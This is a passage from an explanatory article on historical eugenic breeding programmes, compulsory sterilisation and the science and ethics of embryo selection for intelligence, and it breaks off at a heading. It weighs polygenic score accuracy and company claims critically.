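Nobody measured the children's intelligence, and the first practical intelligence test did not appear until 1905. Noyes and Noyes compared death rates instead. By 1921, six of the 58 children had died, compared with about 45 expected from American death rates from 1870. Among 44 children born in the community before the selection began, deaths had reached 83 per cent of the expected number.

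Better care could explain much of this difference. The earlier births began in 1847, eight years before the community's income first exceeded its expenses. Ten of those children died before age five, compared with one of the later group. The later children had good food, nursing and quarantine from infectious disease. Noyes and Noyes called their account tentative and wanted specialists unconnected with the experiment to assess it.

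The experiment ended in August 1879, when the community gave up its marriage system amid outside hostility and internal quarrels. Of the 55 selected children who reached marriageable age, 18 married within the group, 32 married outsiders and five stayed single. Their own children were born between 1890 and 1917. Comparing the midpoints of the two birth periods gives an average generation of about thirty years.

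Only 28 of those 98 grandchildren had two parents from the experiment. If the outside spouses were genetically average, the grandchildren kept about 64 per cent of any genetic lead their parents had. If a programme gained 10.5 points from selection in every generation but lost part of its lead to outside marriage at this rate, the lead would level off at about 19 points. The closed population in the earlier example would gain almost 90 points in ten generations. The loss would be smaller in practice, because clever people tend to marry each other.

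### Muller's "germinal choice" and the sperm bank

Hermann Muller won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for showing that X-rays cause mutations. According to *Hermann Joseph Muller* (Carlson, 2009), he spent much of his life promoting eugenics while attacking most of the people who practised it. At a eugenics congress in New York in 1932, he argued that American eugenicists had no good evidence for treating poverty and crime as largely innate. He said that only a society that gave all children equal opportunities could run a successful eugenics programme.

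Muller thought the Soviet Union might become such a society. He moved there and sent Stalin a translation of his book *Out of the Night*, with a long letter proposing a breeding programme. But Soviet officials were turning against genetics. During Stalin's purges, the state executed two geneticists who had worked with Muller, including one who had advised him to approach the leadership. Muller left to join the Republican side in the Spanish Civil War.

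In the 1950s Hermann Muller revived the idea as a voluntary scheme he called germinal choice. Couples could choose to use sperm or eggs from people they admired, in the hope of having healthier, wiser and more caring children. He still wanted to change the whole population. Time's *Frozen Fatherhood* quotes him as warning that below-average intelligence was becoming less of a hindrance to having children, and that "the equal sacredness of every life" was incompatible with human progress and even survival.

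Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof spectacles, took up the plan. His statements were cruder than Muller's. WTKR's *What ever happened to the sperm bank just for super smart people* (2014) quotes him as saying that a poorer gene pool would produce more "useless and detrimental individuals". Carlson reports that Muller refused to endorse a sperm bank planned in California because it rested on the values of the old eugenics, and that he had come to prefer no eugenics to bad eugenics. Muller died in 1967, and Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in California in 1980.

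Only three laureates ever gave sperm to what newspapers called the Nobel Prize sperm bank, and none continued after the publicity. According to Slate, the bank's first director, Paul Smith, tried to recruit future laureates instead. He approached about 100 men in four years, and between six and ten agreed. Women had to be married but didn't have to meet any intellectual standard. Hundreds applied in the first few years, and the bank refused only two, both on medical grounds. The bank therefore selected only the fathers, and it judged them by achievement instead of test scores.

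If the donors had an average IQ of 145, which is a generous assumption, and the mothers an average of 100, the parents together would average 22.5 points above the population mean. With a heritability of 0.4, their children would average 109. About 8 per cent of the children would score above 130, compared with about 2 per cent of the general population. The bank produced 219 children before it closed in 1999, so perhaps two of them would score above 145. Even if a gain of this size were real, it would be hard to detect in a handful of families.

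Only a handful of the children have been studied publicly. In *The "Genius Babies" Grow Up* (2001), Slate covered 15 of them, seven of whom had the same donor. Many did very well at school, according to their parents. But the families had volunteered, there were no test scores, and the parents were unusually attentive. Many of the mothers were doctors or nurses, so their children might have done well with any donor. Graham had hoped to prove that genes control intelligence, and Slate concluded that by this standard his sperm bank "flopped". The bank also produced too few children to have had much effect on average intelligence in the United States, where about four million babies are born each year.

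### Singapore's graduate mothers

Singapore is the clearest modern case of a government trying to change which parents had more children. The government had discouraged large families for years, and by 1980 the average number of children per woman had fallen to 1.82, according to the Singapore Women's Hall of Fame's *Our Perplexing Population Problem*. In 1983 the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, warned that graduate women were marrying late or not at all and having too few children, which he thought would shrink the country's pool of talent. Women without degrees were having more children, but the government did not accept this as a solution, according to openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore*.

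TheHomeGround Asia's *Feminist flashpoints in Singapore* describes the measures that followed in 1984. Graduate mothers with at least three children got priority in choosing primary schools, and married women with enough school qualifications could claim large tax reliefs. A new government agency arranged for graduates to meet one another. The state also offered S$10,000 to women under 30 who had passed no O-levels (exams taken at about sixteen) if they agreed to be sterilised after one or two children.

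Singapore's voters disliked the scheme, and people saw it as a major reason why the ruling party's share of the vote fell by more than ten percentage points in 1984, according to *Parliamentary General Election 1984*, an account on a website about the country's elections. Some critics also called the policies racist because they seemed to favour the Chinese majority, according to *Past measures*, a university course blog. The government changed the policies in 1985.

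The policies targeted education, which is a rough proxy for intelligence and a rougher one for genes. A scheme that lasted about a year could not have raised intelligence much anyway. Suppose 5 per cent of mothers were graduates, they and their husbands averaged 15 IQ points above everyone else's mean of roughly 100, and the incentives persuaded all of them to have three children instead of two. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average would rise by about 0.15 points.

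Oneida, the sperm bank and Singapore all failed as tests of breeding for intelligence because nobody tested the children against a suitable comparison group and none of the programmes lasted a full generation. They do show how hard it is to sustain strong selection when people can refuse, leave or vote.

### Compulsory sterilisation

Governments found it easier to stop people from having children than to make chosen couples have more. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and about thirty other American states followed. Historians usually estimate that these states sterilised more than 60,000 people, about a third of them in California. Many were poor, lived in institutions or had been diagnosed with "feeble-mindedness", a vague label that could cover both severe disability and behaviour officials disliked.

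One of them was Carrie Buck of Virginia. A relative of her foster parents raped her when she was 17, and the family had her committed to a state institution after she became pregnant. In 1927 the Supreme Court voted eight to one to uphold Virginia's decision to sterilise her. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough", referring to Buck, her mother and her baby daughter. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer had colluded with the other side and that her school record was ordinary. Her daughter made the honour roll before dying of an illness at eight.

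Some states relied openly on IQ scores. North Carolina's Eugenics Board treated a score below 70 as evidence for sterilisation. The state counts about 7,600 people sterilised under its programme between 1929 and 1974. In 2013 the state legislature set aside $10 million to compensate survivors.

Nazi Germany passed its sterilisation law in July 1933. Special courts, each with a judge and two doctors, decided whether to sterilise people with conditions such as schizophrenia, epilepsy, deafness and supposed feeble-mindedness. In 1934, according to the historian Robert Proctor, the courts ordered sterilisation in 56,244 of the 64,499 cases they decided. Gisela Bock, who wrote the standard work on the subject, estimated that the regime sterilised about 400,000 people. Several thousand died as a result, most of them women. From 1939 the regime also murdered disabled people. Its own records list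 70,273 people killed in gas chambers by August 1941, and historians put the total by the end of the war at 250,000 or more.

Even on the eugenicists' own assumptions, sterilisation could hardly have changed the average intelligence of either country. Suppose that the 60,000 Americans sterilised had the lowest IQ scores in a population of 120 million, and that all of them would otherwise have had children. With a heritability of 0.4, sterilising them would have raised the next generation's average by about one hundredth of an IQ point. For the 400,000 people sterilised in Germany, the gain would have been about a tenth of a point.

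### The moral objections

The most obvious objection is coercion. Selection is strong only if most people don't have children, and most people want children. A state that enforced the first rule in the table would have to prevent nine people in ten from having them. Weaker rules would coerce fewer people but achieve less.

People can formally consent to a breeding program and still be coerced. Members of the Oneida community had offered themselves for the experiment, but by the time Mary Jones and Victor Hawley wanted a child together, the leaders controlled their home, work and social life. The committee refused, and the leaders ordered the couple to separate for two months. Jones later had a stillborn child by another man, and she and Hawley left in 1877.

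A second objection is that breeding treats people as means to somebody else's ends. Galton wanted children who would serve the state, and Lee wanted to protect a national pool of talent. Oneida's young women offered themselves as "living sacrifices". The children may also feel burdened by the purpose they were born to serve. Doron Blake, the sperm bank's best-known child, resented what people expected of him because of his genes, according to Slate.

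People also disagree about what counts as better. Noyes put spiritual qualities first, but his son Theodore, a doctor who led the Oneida committee, gave more weight to physical health. Graham first recruited scientists as donors, then added athletes, artists and businessmen because his clients wanted them. All his donors were white. Those with the power to settle such disagreements have usually favoured people like themselves.

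Eugenics harmed the people its supporters judged inferior. The conference volume that contains Noyes and Noyes's paper includes a talk by Amos Butler, a charity official in Indiana, who estimated that the state had 44,284 "feeble-minded" residents. He described at length the dirt and clutter of their homes and the bad roads, which are signs of poverty at least as much as of heredity. In a discussion at the same congress, another speaker reported having castrated people to stop them from having children. Believing that a whole class of people should not have been born may make it easier to neglect or injure those who already exist.

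### Leaving the choice to parents

Those who defend genetic selection today mostly agree that the state should not decide who has children. Bostrom writes in *Human Genetic Enhancements* that the worst abuses of eugenics would not have happened if parents had made their own choices. He would still ban changes meant to harm a child or limit its opportunities. For the foreseeable future, he would not make enhancement compulsory, except perhaps in extreme cases with no alternative treatment. He responds to the worry that parents would treat selected children as products by saying that parents seem to love children conceived by IVF as much as any others.

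This is a good reply to the charge that all selection leads to sterilisation laws. It does little to support selective breeding, though, because parents who choose freely marry whom they like and have as many children as they like. The reply applies better to techniques that let a couple select among their own potential children.

Critics answer that parents can face heavy pressure even when no law compels them. S$10,000 is a much bigger inducement to a poor woman than to a rich one. Bostrom himself lists taxes, subsidies, genetic counselling and social approval among the ways a society could steer parents' choices. If most families selected for intelligence, others might feel they had to do the same so their children could compete for schools and jobs.

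Bostrom accepts part of this. He points out that extra height mainly helps a person relative to others, so nobody would gain if everyone grew two inches taller, whereas better health is good for its own sake. Intelligence brings both kinds of benefit. A cleverer person may take a job that somebody else would have had, but may also get more enjoyment from thinking and contribute more to others. If greater intelligence helps other people more than it harms them, Bostrom sees a case for encouraging parents to select for it.

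Unequal access is harder to deal with. Rich families could add genetic advantages to the good schools and connections they already have, and Bostrom considers whether such a society might eventually split into separate species. He suggests subsidising enhancement for poor families, and adds that early techniques might reduce inequality if curing serious genetic diseases proved easier than improving healthy people. Subsidies would help with the cost, but a government would have to decide which traits to pay for, and so would influence what sort of children people have even if parents made the final choice.

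## How would selecting embryos replace breeding, and how well does DNA predict intelligence?

Embryo selection suits free parental choice better than breeding does, because parents choose among their own embryos. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, often end up with several embryos and have to choose which to implant first. The embryos inherit different halves of each parent's DNA, so they differ genetically as much as brothers and sisters do. The clinic can only estimate an embryo's future intelligence from its DNA, so the gain from selection depends on how well DNA predicts intelligence.

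### The best of ten embryos

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out what a perfect prediction would be worth in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), the paper behind the table in Bostrom's book. With an SD of 7.5 IQ points among a couple's embryos, implanting the best one instead of one at random gives an average gain of

gain = *i* × 7.5

where *i* is the average lead, in SDs, of the best embryo in a batch. It is 0.56 for a batch of two, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, which gives the table's 11.5 points for the best of ten and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. Large batches add so little because an eleventh embryo has one chance in eleven of beating the first ten, while the thousand-and-first has about one chance in a thousand, and would probably win by a smaller margin.

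*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, calls the 7.5 points conservative, because siblings' IQs typically vary around the family average with an SD of 7 to 11 points. But the upper end of that range describes test scores, which also vary with illness, schooling and luck, and a clinic can select only on the genetic part. The post also notes that the best and worst of ten embryos would differ by about 23 points. That is twice the gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one, since the worst lies about as far below the average as the best lies above it.

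A couple whose children would average 100 could therefore expect about 111 or 112 from the best of ten embryos, even with perfect knowledge. The paper's abstract, reproduced from the preprint in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New Paper* (2013), forecasts effects over fifty years that may be significant but are "likely not drastic". The paper predicts very large changes only if clinics could also grow eggs and sperm from stem cells. The institute employed Shulman when he began the work.

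### Ten generations in a dish

With such eggs and sperm, a laboratory could run a breeding programme on embryos. Shulman and Bostrom describe four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Fertilise the eggs of one chosen embryo with the sperm of another to make new embryos.
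4. Repeat until the genetic change is as large as the laboratory wants.

Only the embryos from the last round would go into a womb. Each round reshuffles the genetic variants, producing embryos that no single couple could have had. The ceiling of 130 IQ points for ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten assumes perfect information, and even then the gains might not keep adding up over so many rounds.

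Several people invented this procedure independently. *History of Iterated Embryo Selection* traces it to cattle breeding. In 1991 Georges and Massey proposed shortening the generations by collecting eggs from calves before birth. In 1998 Haley and Visscher suggested that breeders could do this without producing a calf, by selecting cultured embryos, making their cells produce eggs and sperm, and repeating the process. They called this "whizzogenetics", and almost everyone forgot about it. Shulman (2009), in *What is multi-generational in vitro embryo selection?*, described the human version for a forecasting website and gave it the name now used, iterated embryo selection. MIRI credits itself with the first description, which is correct for humans, but Haley and Visscher had described the livestock version about a decade earlier.

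The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached the same idea separately and called it "in vitro eugenics". In *In vitro eugenics*, Sparrow (2013) estimates that each generation would take four to six months. Sperm need about 70 days to form in the body, but might need only 35 in a dish. Eggs take about six months in the body and possibly less in the laboratory. A new embryo must then grow for a week before researchers can take stem cells from it, which need at least another 28 days to form a usable colony. Ten rounds would therefore take three to five years, compared with 250 to 300 years for ten generations of adults. A laboratory could also freeze its embryos and cross them with embryos from any earlier round. The children from the last round would still need about two decades to grow up.

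The first of Shulman and Bostrom's two main caveats is inbreeding. If a laboratory crossed two embryos from the same couple, their offspring would on average inherit identical DNA from both parents across a quarter of the genome. The paper suggests starting with many donors or using much of the selection to remove variants that are harmful in two copies.

The second caveat is that parents would lose most of their genetic connection to the child. Each parent normally supplies half of a child's DNA, but if the laboratory crosses unrelated lines for two further rounds, each original donor supplies only an eighth on average. Sparrow describes such children as "orphaned at conception", because their immediate genetic parents were embryos that never grew up. A couple could restore the link by crossing eggs or sperm made from the final embryo with their own. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*,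 a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, warns that a cross back to the original donors would undo most of the gain from selection. A human breeding group would likewise lose most of its lead if its members had children with outsiders.

The same analysis includes a guess that a programme would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom note that a laboratory could spread this cost over many children, so the expense might matter less than it first seems. Those children would be closely related to one another.

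Sparrow adds that growing cells in a dish can disturb the chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes are active. Errors too small to matter in one round might add up over ten. The body erases and rewrites most of these marks when it makes eggs and sperm, so each round might correct the errors of the last, but nobody can tell in advance. The procedure would also create and discard a great many embryos, and some countries prohibit creating embryos for research.

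### What an imperfect prediction is worth

No existing score comes near the perfect information in Shulman and Bostrom's model. Suppose that a polygenic score explains a share *R*² of the variance in IQ. Among unrelated people, its predictions then have an SD of 15*R* points. Only half of the genetic variance lies within families, so among one couple's embryos the SD is 15*R*/√2, and the gain becomes

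gain = *i* × 15*R*/√2

If the score explains half the variance, the SD is 7.5 points, as in the original model. If it explains 16 per cent, *R* is 0.4, the SD is 4.2 points and choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 6.5 points. The table applies the formula to other cases, on the assumption that the score predicts intelligence as well within families as between them.

| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
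|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 16% | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 33% | 3.4 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

A mediocre score still gives much of the gain of a better one, because the gain depends on the square root of the variance explained. If the variance explained falls by two-thirds, from 50 per cent to 16 per cent, the gain falls by less than half.

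The 2.5 per cent row roughly matches the state of the science in 2013. A participant in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion from that year, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would then add less than 3 points, and predicted that larger studies would multiply the effect "by at least several fold over the decade". By this formula, going from 2.5 to 16 per cent multiplies the gain by two and a half, so the effect did grow, but more slowly than predicted.

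The result for an individual child would be very uncertain. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, a typical figure, they vary around the family average with an SD of 10.6 points, and a score that explains 16 per cent of that variation leaves most of it unpredicted. With two embryos, the one with the higher score would grow up to have the higher IQ about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. If the couple chose the highest-scoring of ten, the child would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the average they could have expected without testing.

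Karavani and colleagues made the same point in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would add an average of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 cm of height. In most of the large families they studied, whose children were already grown, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

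A weaker score also reduces the maximum gain from iterated selection. At 16 per cent, each round would yield about 57 per cent as much as with perfect information, so the maximum gain after ten rounds would fall from 130 points to about 74. Even this assumes that the score stays equally accurate in every round.

### How accurate the scores are

Researchers measure a polygenic score's accuracy on people whose data they didn't use to build it. For several years, the standard score for intelligence came from a study of about 270,000 people. It predicts about 5 per cent of the variance in intelligence among adults, according to *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores*. Researchers have since improved on this, partly by using data from studies of education. Far more people have reported their years of schooling than have taken an IQ test, and many of the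 same variants affect both schooling and intelligence. But years of schooling also depend on patience and ambition, so choosing embryos by such a score would select for those traits too.

Lin (2026) estimates in *What do polygenic scores really predict?* that the best current scores account for up to 18 per cent of the differences between people in cognitive and educational outcomes. Herasight, a company that sells embryo testing, reports a similar figure in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. Its score had a correlation of 0.406 with results on a reasoning test in UK Biobank, a British health study of half a million volunteers. Squaring this shows that the score accounts for 16.4 per cent of the variance in test results, with a margin of error from 15.1 to 17.9.

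The Biobank test has thirteen questions and a two-minute time limit, so a person's result depends a good deal on luck, which weakens its correlation with anything else. If about 65 per cent of the variance in such a test reflects lasting ability, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as 0.36. Researchers routinely correct for this, but the corrected figure describes how well the genetic score predicts an ability that nobody has measured directly.

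Herasight's researchers followed this up in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026). They have not fully disclosed how they build the score, because the company sells it. That would normally be a serious weakness, so they repeated the analysis with a score made from public data. The findings held, according to the abstract as quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title. The company has an interest in validating its own product, but outside researchers can check the public version.

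### Siblings and the home they share

A score can predict well among unrelated people but poorly among one couple's embryos. Parents who carry variants that favour learning may also own many books and help with homework. Their children inherit many of those variants and benefit from the books and help, so a score based on the variants predicts their results partly through the home. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so this part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them. Scores can also pick up differences in wealth or region that correlate with ancestry.

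Comparing siblings removes these effects, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of each gene at random. Researchers at King's College London have done much of this work with twins. In 2019 Selzam and colleagues found that scores for intelligence and school achievement predicted differences between families about 60 per cent more strongly than differences between fraternal twins in the same family. Scores for height and other non-cognitive traits showed no such gap. Much of the gap disappeared after they adjusted for the families' socioeconomic status. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), also at King's, return to the comparison because, among behavioural traits, scores best predict cognitive and educational ones, which are also the most exposed to these effects.

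Any loss of this kind reduces the gain from selection proportionally. If a score's effect is a quarter smaller within families than in the whole population, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 4.9 points instead of 6.5.

Herasight's evidence comes from 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank. According to the 2026 abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, the association within families is about 0.45 after correcting for the test's unreliability. If this means that ability rises by 0.45 SDs for each SD of the score, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 7.3 points, slightly more than in the uncorrected calculation. The sibling data are the best evidence so far that a modern score can predict differences between siblings. But the volunteers were born between the 1930s and the 1970s, and a score that predicted well for them might predict differently for children in school today.

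The siblings with higher scores also had better jobs and a lower risk of diabetes and heart disease, and the researchers found no substantial harmful side effects. At least for small changes, this weakens Denton's objection that genes with many functions make selection for intelligence unworkable. Siblings differ by only a few points of predicted IQ, so we can't tell from this comparison what would happen to an embryo fifty or a hundred points outside the usual range.

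### Loss of accuracy across ancestries

Most people in the underlying studies have European ancestry, and the scores work less well for everyone else. A variant in a score is often only a marker, which predicts intelligence because people who have it tend to carry a causal variant nearby on the chromosome. In populations with a different history, the two variants may occur together less often, and their frequencies also differ.

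The Herasight paper estimates that its score retains 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans. If the same fraction applies to embryos, an African American couple choosing among ten would gain about 4.3 points, compared with 6.5 for a European couple. For the same reasons, a difference between two populations' average genetic scores is not reliable evidence about their intelligence.

This would also complicate iterated selection. A laboratory would want donors of varied ancestry, to avoid inbreeding and gather more of the favourable variants, but a score is least reliable when the embryos' ancestry differs from that of the people who supplied the data.

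### The missing heritability

Twin studies attribute far more of the variation in intelligence to genes than any DNA score can explain. They compare identical twins, who share all their genetic variants, with fraternal twins, who share half of the variants that differ between people. If identical twins' IQs correlate at 0.80 and fraternal twins' at 0.50, researchers double the difference to get a heritability of 0.60. Estimates for adults are usually between 0.5 and 0.8. A DNA score that explains 16 or 18 per cent of the variation accounts for only a fraction of that, and geneticists call the rest the missing heritability.

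Part of the gap is due to limited data. Researchers can estimate the total influence of common variants without identifying any of them, by checking whether unrelated people who share slightly more variants have slightly more similar IQs. The study of 270,000 people put this total at 19 per cent. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* combined many smaller studies and arrived at more than 33 per cent, or more than 44 per cent if the participants had taken better tests. Larger samples let a score approach the total because they make the estimate for each variant more precise.

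The rest of the gap between the estimates from common variants and from twins has several possible causes, including rare variants, which most DNA tests miss. Wainschtein and colleagues reported in 2025 that sequencing whole genomes in UK Biobank recovered, on average across 34 traits, about 88 per cent of the heritability they had estimated from relatives, including 20 per cent from rare variants. That average may not hold for intelligence, but it shows that whole-genome sequencing can find some of the missing heritability.

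Twin studies may also overestimate heritability. The calculation assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' are, but people may treat identical twins more similarly. Interactions between genetic variants also inflate the estimate, because identical twins share every combination of variants while fraternal twins share relatively few of the complicated ones. Doubling the difference in similarity between the two kinds of twins therefore exaggerates the additive part of heritability. But clever people tend to marry each other, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and lowers the estimate.

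The potential gain from embryo selection depends on which explanation is right. If additive variants account for half the variance and larger studies can find them, choosing the best of ten embryos could one day add the full 11.5 points. If they account for a third, the maximum gain is about 9 points, the figure *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives. If they account for a fifth, the maximum is 7.3 points, and today's scores are already close to it. Interactions between variants could be real and still be of little use to a clinic that adds up separate effects.

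### What the companies are selling

Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, charges about $6,000 to score up to 20 embryos on IQ, disease risk and eye colour. Simplify's company profile, *Nucleus Genomics*, includes a headline from 27 September 2026 that the firm's new model "can add 14 IQ points". But Komando (2026) explains in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that the 14 points are the gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch. Parents who skipped the test would implant an embryo more or less at random, so the best embryo should be compared with the average one, and the gain is about half the gap, or 7 points. Komando cites one outside analysis that puts the gain closer to 5.

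The gap also depends heavily on the number of embryos. To produce a gap of 14 points, a score would have to explain about 12 per cent of the variance with 20 embryos, 18 per cent with ten and about 32 per cent with five. Herasight's score and the best scores at King's explain far less than 32 per cent. IVF patients usually have about five embryos, according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*. With five embryos and a score that explains 16 per cent, the gap would be 10 points and the gain 5, which is what the outside analysis found.

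Herasight advertises a gain of 6 to 9 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Its reported association of 0.45 would produce a gain of 6 points with six embryos and 9 with twenty, so the claim is consistent with the company's own research if a couple has that many to choose from. Herasight has also called its rival Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. Herasight stands to gain from criticizing a competitor, but in September 2026 the advertising industry's watchdog also told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it could accurately pick the embryo with the highest IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, says clinics shouldn't yet offer this kind of testing.

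All these figures assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child. But some embryos have abnormal chromosomes, some don't survive freezing, and many fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so parents often have to use their second or third choice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses with records from two groups of IVF patients. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the best score available in 2016 would in theory have added about 3 IQ points, but the model's realistic gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points. If a modern score roughly doubles those figures, the gains would be between 0.8 and 1.5 points. Younger couples who collected many embryos over several rounds of treatment would do better, but few people would go through that for a few IQ points.

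### No results from children yet

Nobody has shown that choosing embryos for their predicted IQ produces more intelligent children. The first child screened as an embryo with polygenic scores was born in 2020, and companies began selling IQ predictions for embryos later. IQ tests at age five or six also predict adult intelligence only moderately well.

A proper trial would randomly assign couples to implant either the embryo with the highest score or one picked at random, and test the children years later. It would need roughly 140 children in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, and about 900 in each for a gain of 2 points. Clinics could probably recruit the smaller number, but few parents who had paid for a ranking would agree to have it ignored.

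The sibling studies are a reasonable substitute for testing a single round of embryo selection, since inheritance already assigns variants to siblings at random. They can't show how well iterated selection would work, because it would create combinations of variants that no existing siblings have. Sparrow thinks the only real test would be to create such a child and study it over its lifetime.

He also argues that embryo breeders would need to know which genes, in which combinations, produce the trait they want. Small changes don't require that knowledge, since maize breeders raised oil content without it. But the maize breeders measured the kernels in every generation, so they would soon have noticed if their method had stopped working. A laboratory running ten rounds of selection on embryos could not check its results until the first children were old enough to test, perhaps a decade after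 the last round.

### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Clinics can already select once among a couple's embryos. Iterated selection would require making working human eggs and sperm from stem cells on demand, which researchers can't yet do. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies this as the main technical obstacle.

Research on making eggs and sperm from stem cells is much further along in mice than in humans. By 2012 Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan had used stem cells to make mouse sperm and eggs that led to live pups, though the cells had to spend part of their development inside an animal. In 2016 Hayashi's team made eggs entirely in a dish, starting from adult mouse cells. In 2023 they made eggs from the cells of male mice, and 630 embryos produced seven pups.

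Progress with human cells has been slower and more difficult. In 2018 a group in Kyoto led by Mitinori Saitou turned human stem cells into oogonia, the precursors of eggs, by growing them for about four months with mouse ovary cells. In 2024 the group produced precursors of both eggs and sperm in very large numbers without the mouse cells, and reset many of the chemical marks on their DNA. This bears on Sparrow's worry about accumulating errors. But the cells had not completed meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes and shuffles the parents' variants. Without it, an egg has the wrong number of chromosomes and a breeder has no new combinations of variants to select from.

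A team at Oregon Health & Science University tried a different route in 2025. They replaced the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from human skin cells, then induced the eggs to discard half of the chromosomes. They fertilised 82 of these eggs, and about 9 per cent developed for six days, to the stage at which clinics normally transfer embryos. All of the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also uses up a donated egg each time, so it wouldn't provide the unlimited supply of eggs that iterated selection needs.

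By early December 2026 nobody had announced the birth of a child from an egg or sperm grown from stem cells. In 2013 Hayashi estimated that human use might be ten or even fifty years away, and more than ten years have now passed. Infertile couples would need a safe method to work only once per child, but iterated selection would need it to work ten times in succession, each time starting from cells made in the previous round.

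## Would small genetic gains keep adding up far beyond the human range?

Repeated selection would eventually produce combinations of genetic variants that no human has ever had. Every forecast of how intelligent such people would be assumes that the effects measured in today's population would keep adding up. The critics' strongest objection is that the gains might run out, or turn into losses, long before they produced a superintelligence.

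### Hsu's square-root argument

The optimistic case comes from Hsu's *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. In its simplest version, intelligence depends on *N* independent sites, each with equally common plus and minus versions. Each person has one copy of each site, and each plus adds one point.

The average person then has *N*/2 points. Each site contributes a variance of 1/4, and the variances of independent sites add up, so the total variance is *N*/4 and the SD is √*N*/2. Someone with the plus version everywhere would score *N*, which is *N*/2 above average. Measured in SDs, that lead is

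(*N*/2) ÷ (√*N*/2) = √*N*

With 10,000 sites, the average is 5,000, the SD is 50 and the best possible score is 10,000, or 100 SDs above average. The best possible score grows in proportion to *N*, but the SD grows only with √*N*, because in any real person most of the pluses and minuses cancel out.

Ordinary reproduction produces people in only a small part of this range. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* (Nautilus), Hsu estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. The highest of 100 billion random draws from a bell curve would be about 6.7 SDs above the mean, a fifteenth of the way to 100 SDs. Hsu suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been 6 SDs above average, and believes that a human genome could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. He says that 100 SDs would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000,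 but adds that such scores may be meaningless.

The figure of 100 SDs depends on convenient assumptions. Elsewhere in the paper, Hsu uses a model in which minus versions make up only 10 per cent of copies. The average person then has 1,000 minuses and the SD is 30, so removing every minus gains 33 SDs instead of 100. If effect sizes also follow a bell curve, the ceiling falls by a fifth, to 27 SDs. Counting both copies of each site raises it to about 38. These SDs measure the genetic part of intelligence, and each equals 10.6 IQ points at a heritability of 0.5, so the ceiling would be about 400 points above average.

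The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people and estimated that a difference of one SD in ability corresponded to about 40 extra genetic differences. But the count fluctuated randomly by 50 to 100, so he treats the result mainly as evidence that there are not many more than 10,000 variants. If there were a quarter as many, the ceiling would be half as high.

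Even the lower figures are far above the intelligence of any human who has ever lived, so errors in the inputs matter less than the assumption that thousands of small effects would keep adding up in one person.

### Choosing every part for speed

In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*, Myers compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every part solely for speed. The car might be very fast, but nobody would want to drive it, because the novice would have sacrificed safety features, steering and the view through the windscreen. Genes that affect intelligence also affect other traits, so a person with every favourable variant might be badly off in other ways.

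Myers exaggerates the scale of the change. He equates Hsu's 10,000 variants with half of all human genes and imagines an egg with half its genes ripped out and replaced. A variant is usually a change to a single letter of DNA, and by Hsu's count any two people already differ at a few million letters. But a few changes in the wrong places can do a lot of damage, so this doesn't refute the car analogy.

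Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* raises a similar objection to a book by the mathematician Olle Häggström, which described Shulman and Bostrom's calculations. The reviewer says the idea that anyone could combine variants for high IQ without other effects is "wildly incompatible with basic knowledge" of genetics. He also points out that traits that suit a breeder may not suit the organism. Wheat now puts more of its energy into seeds and no longer scatters them, which helps farmers but would be disastrous for a wild plant.

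Intelligence, unlike seed-holding in wheat, usually benefits the one who has it. The warning still applies to a state that breeds people for its own purposes, or to parents who care about exam results more than their child does. A breeder can reduce the problem by also selecting for health, as chicken breeders eventually did.

### What else the variants do

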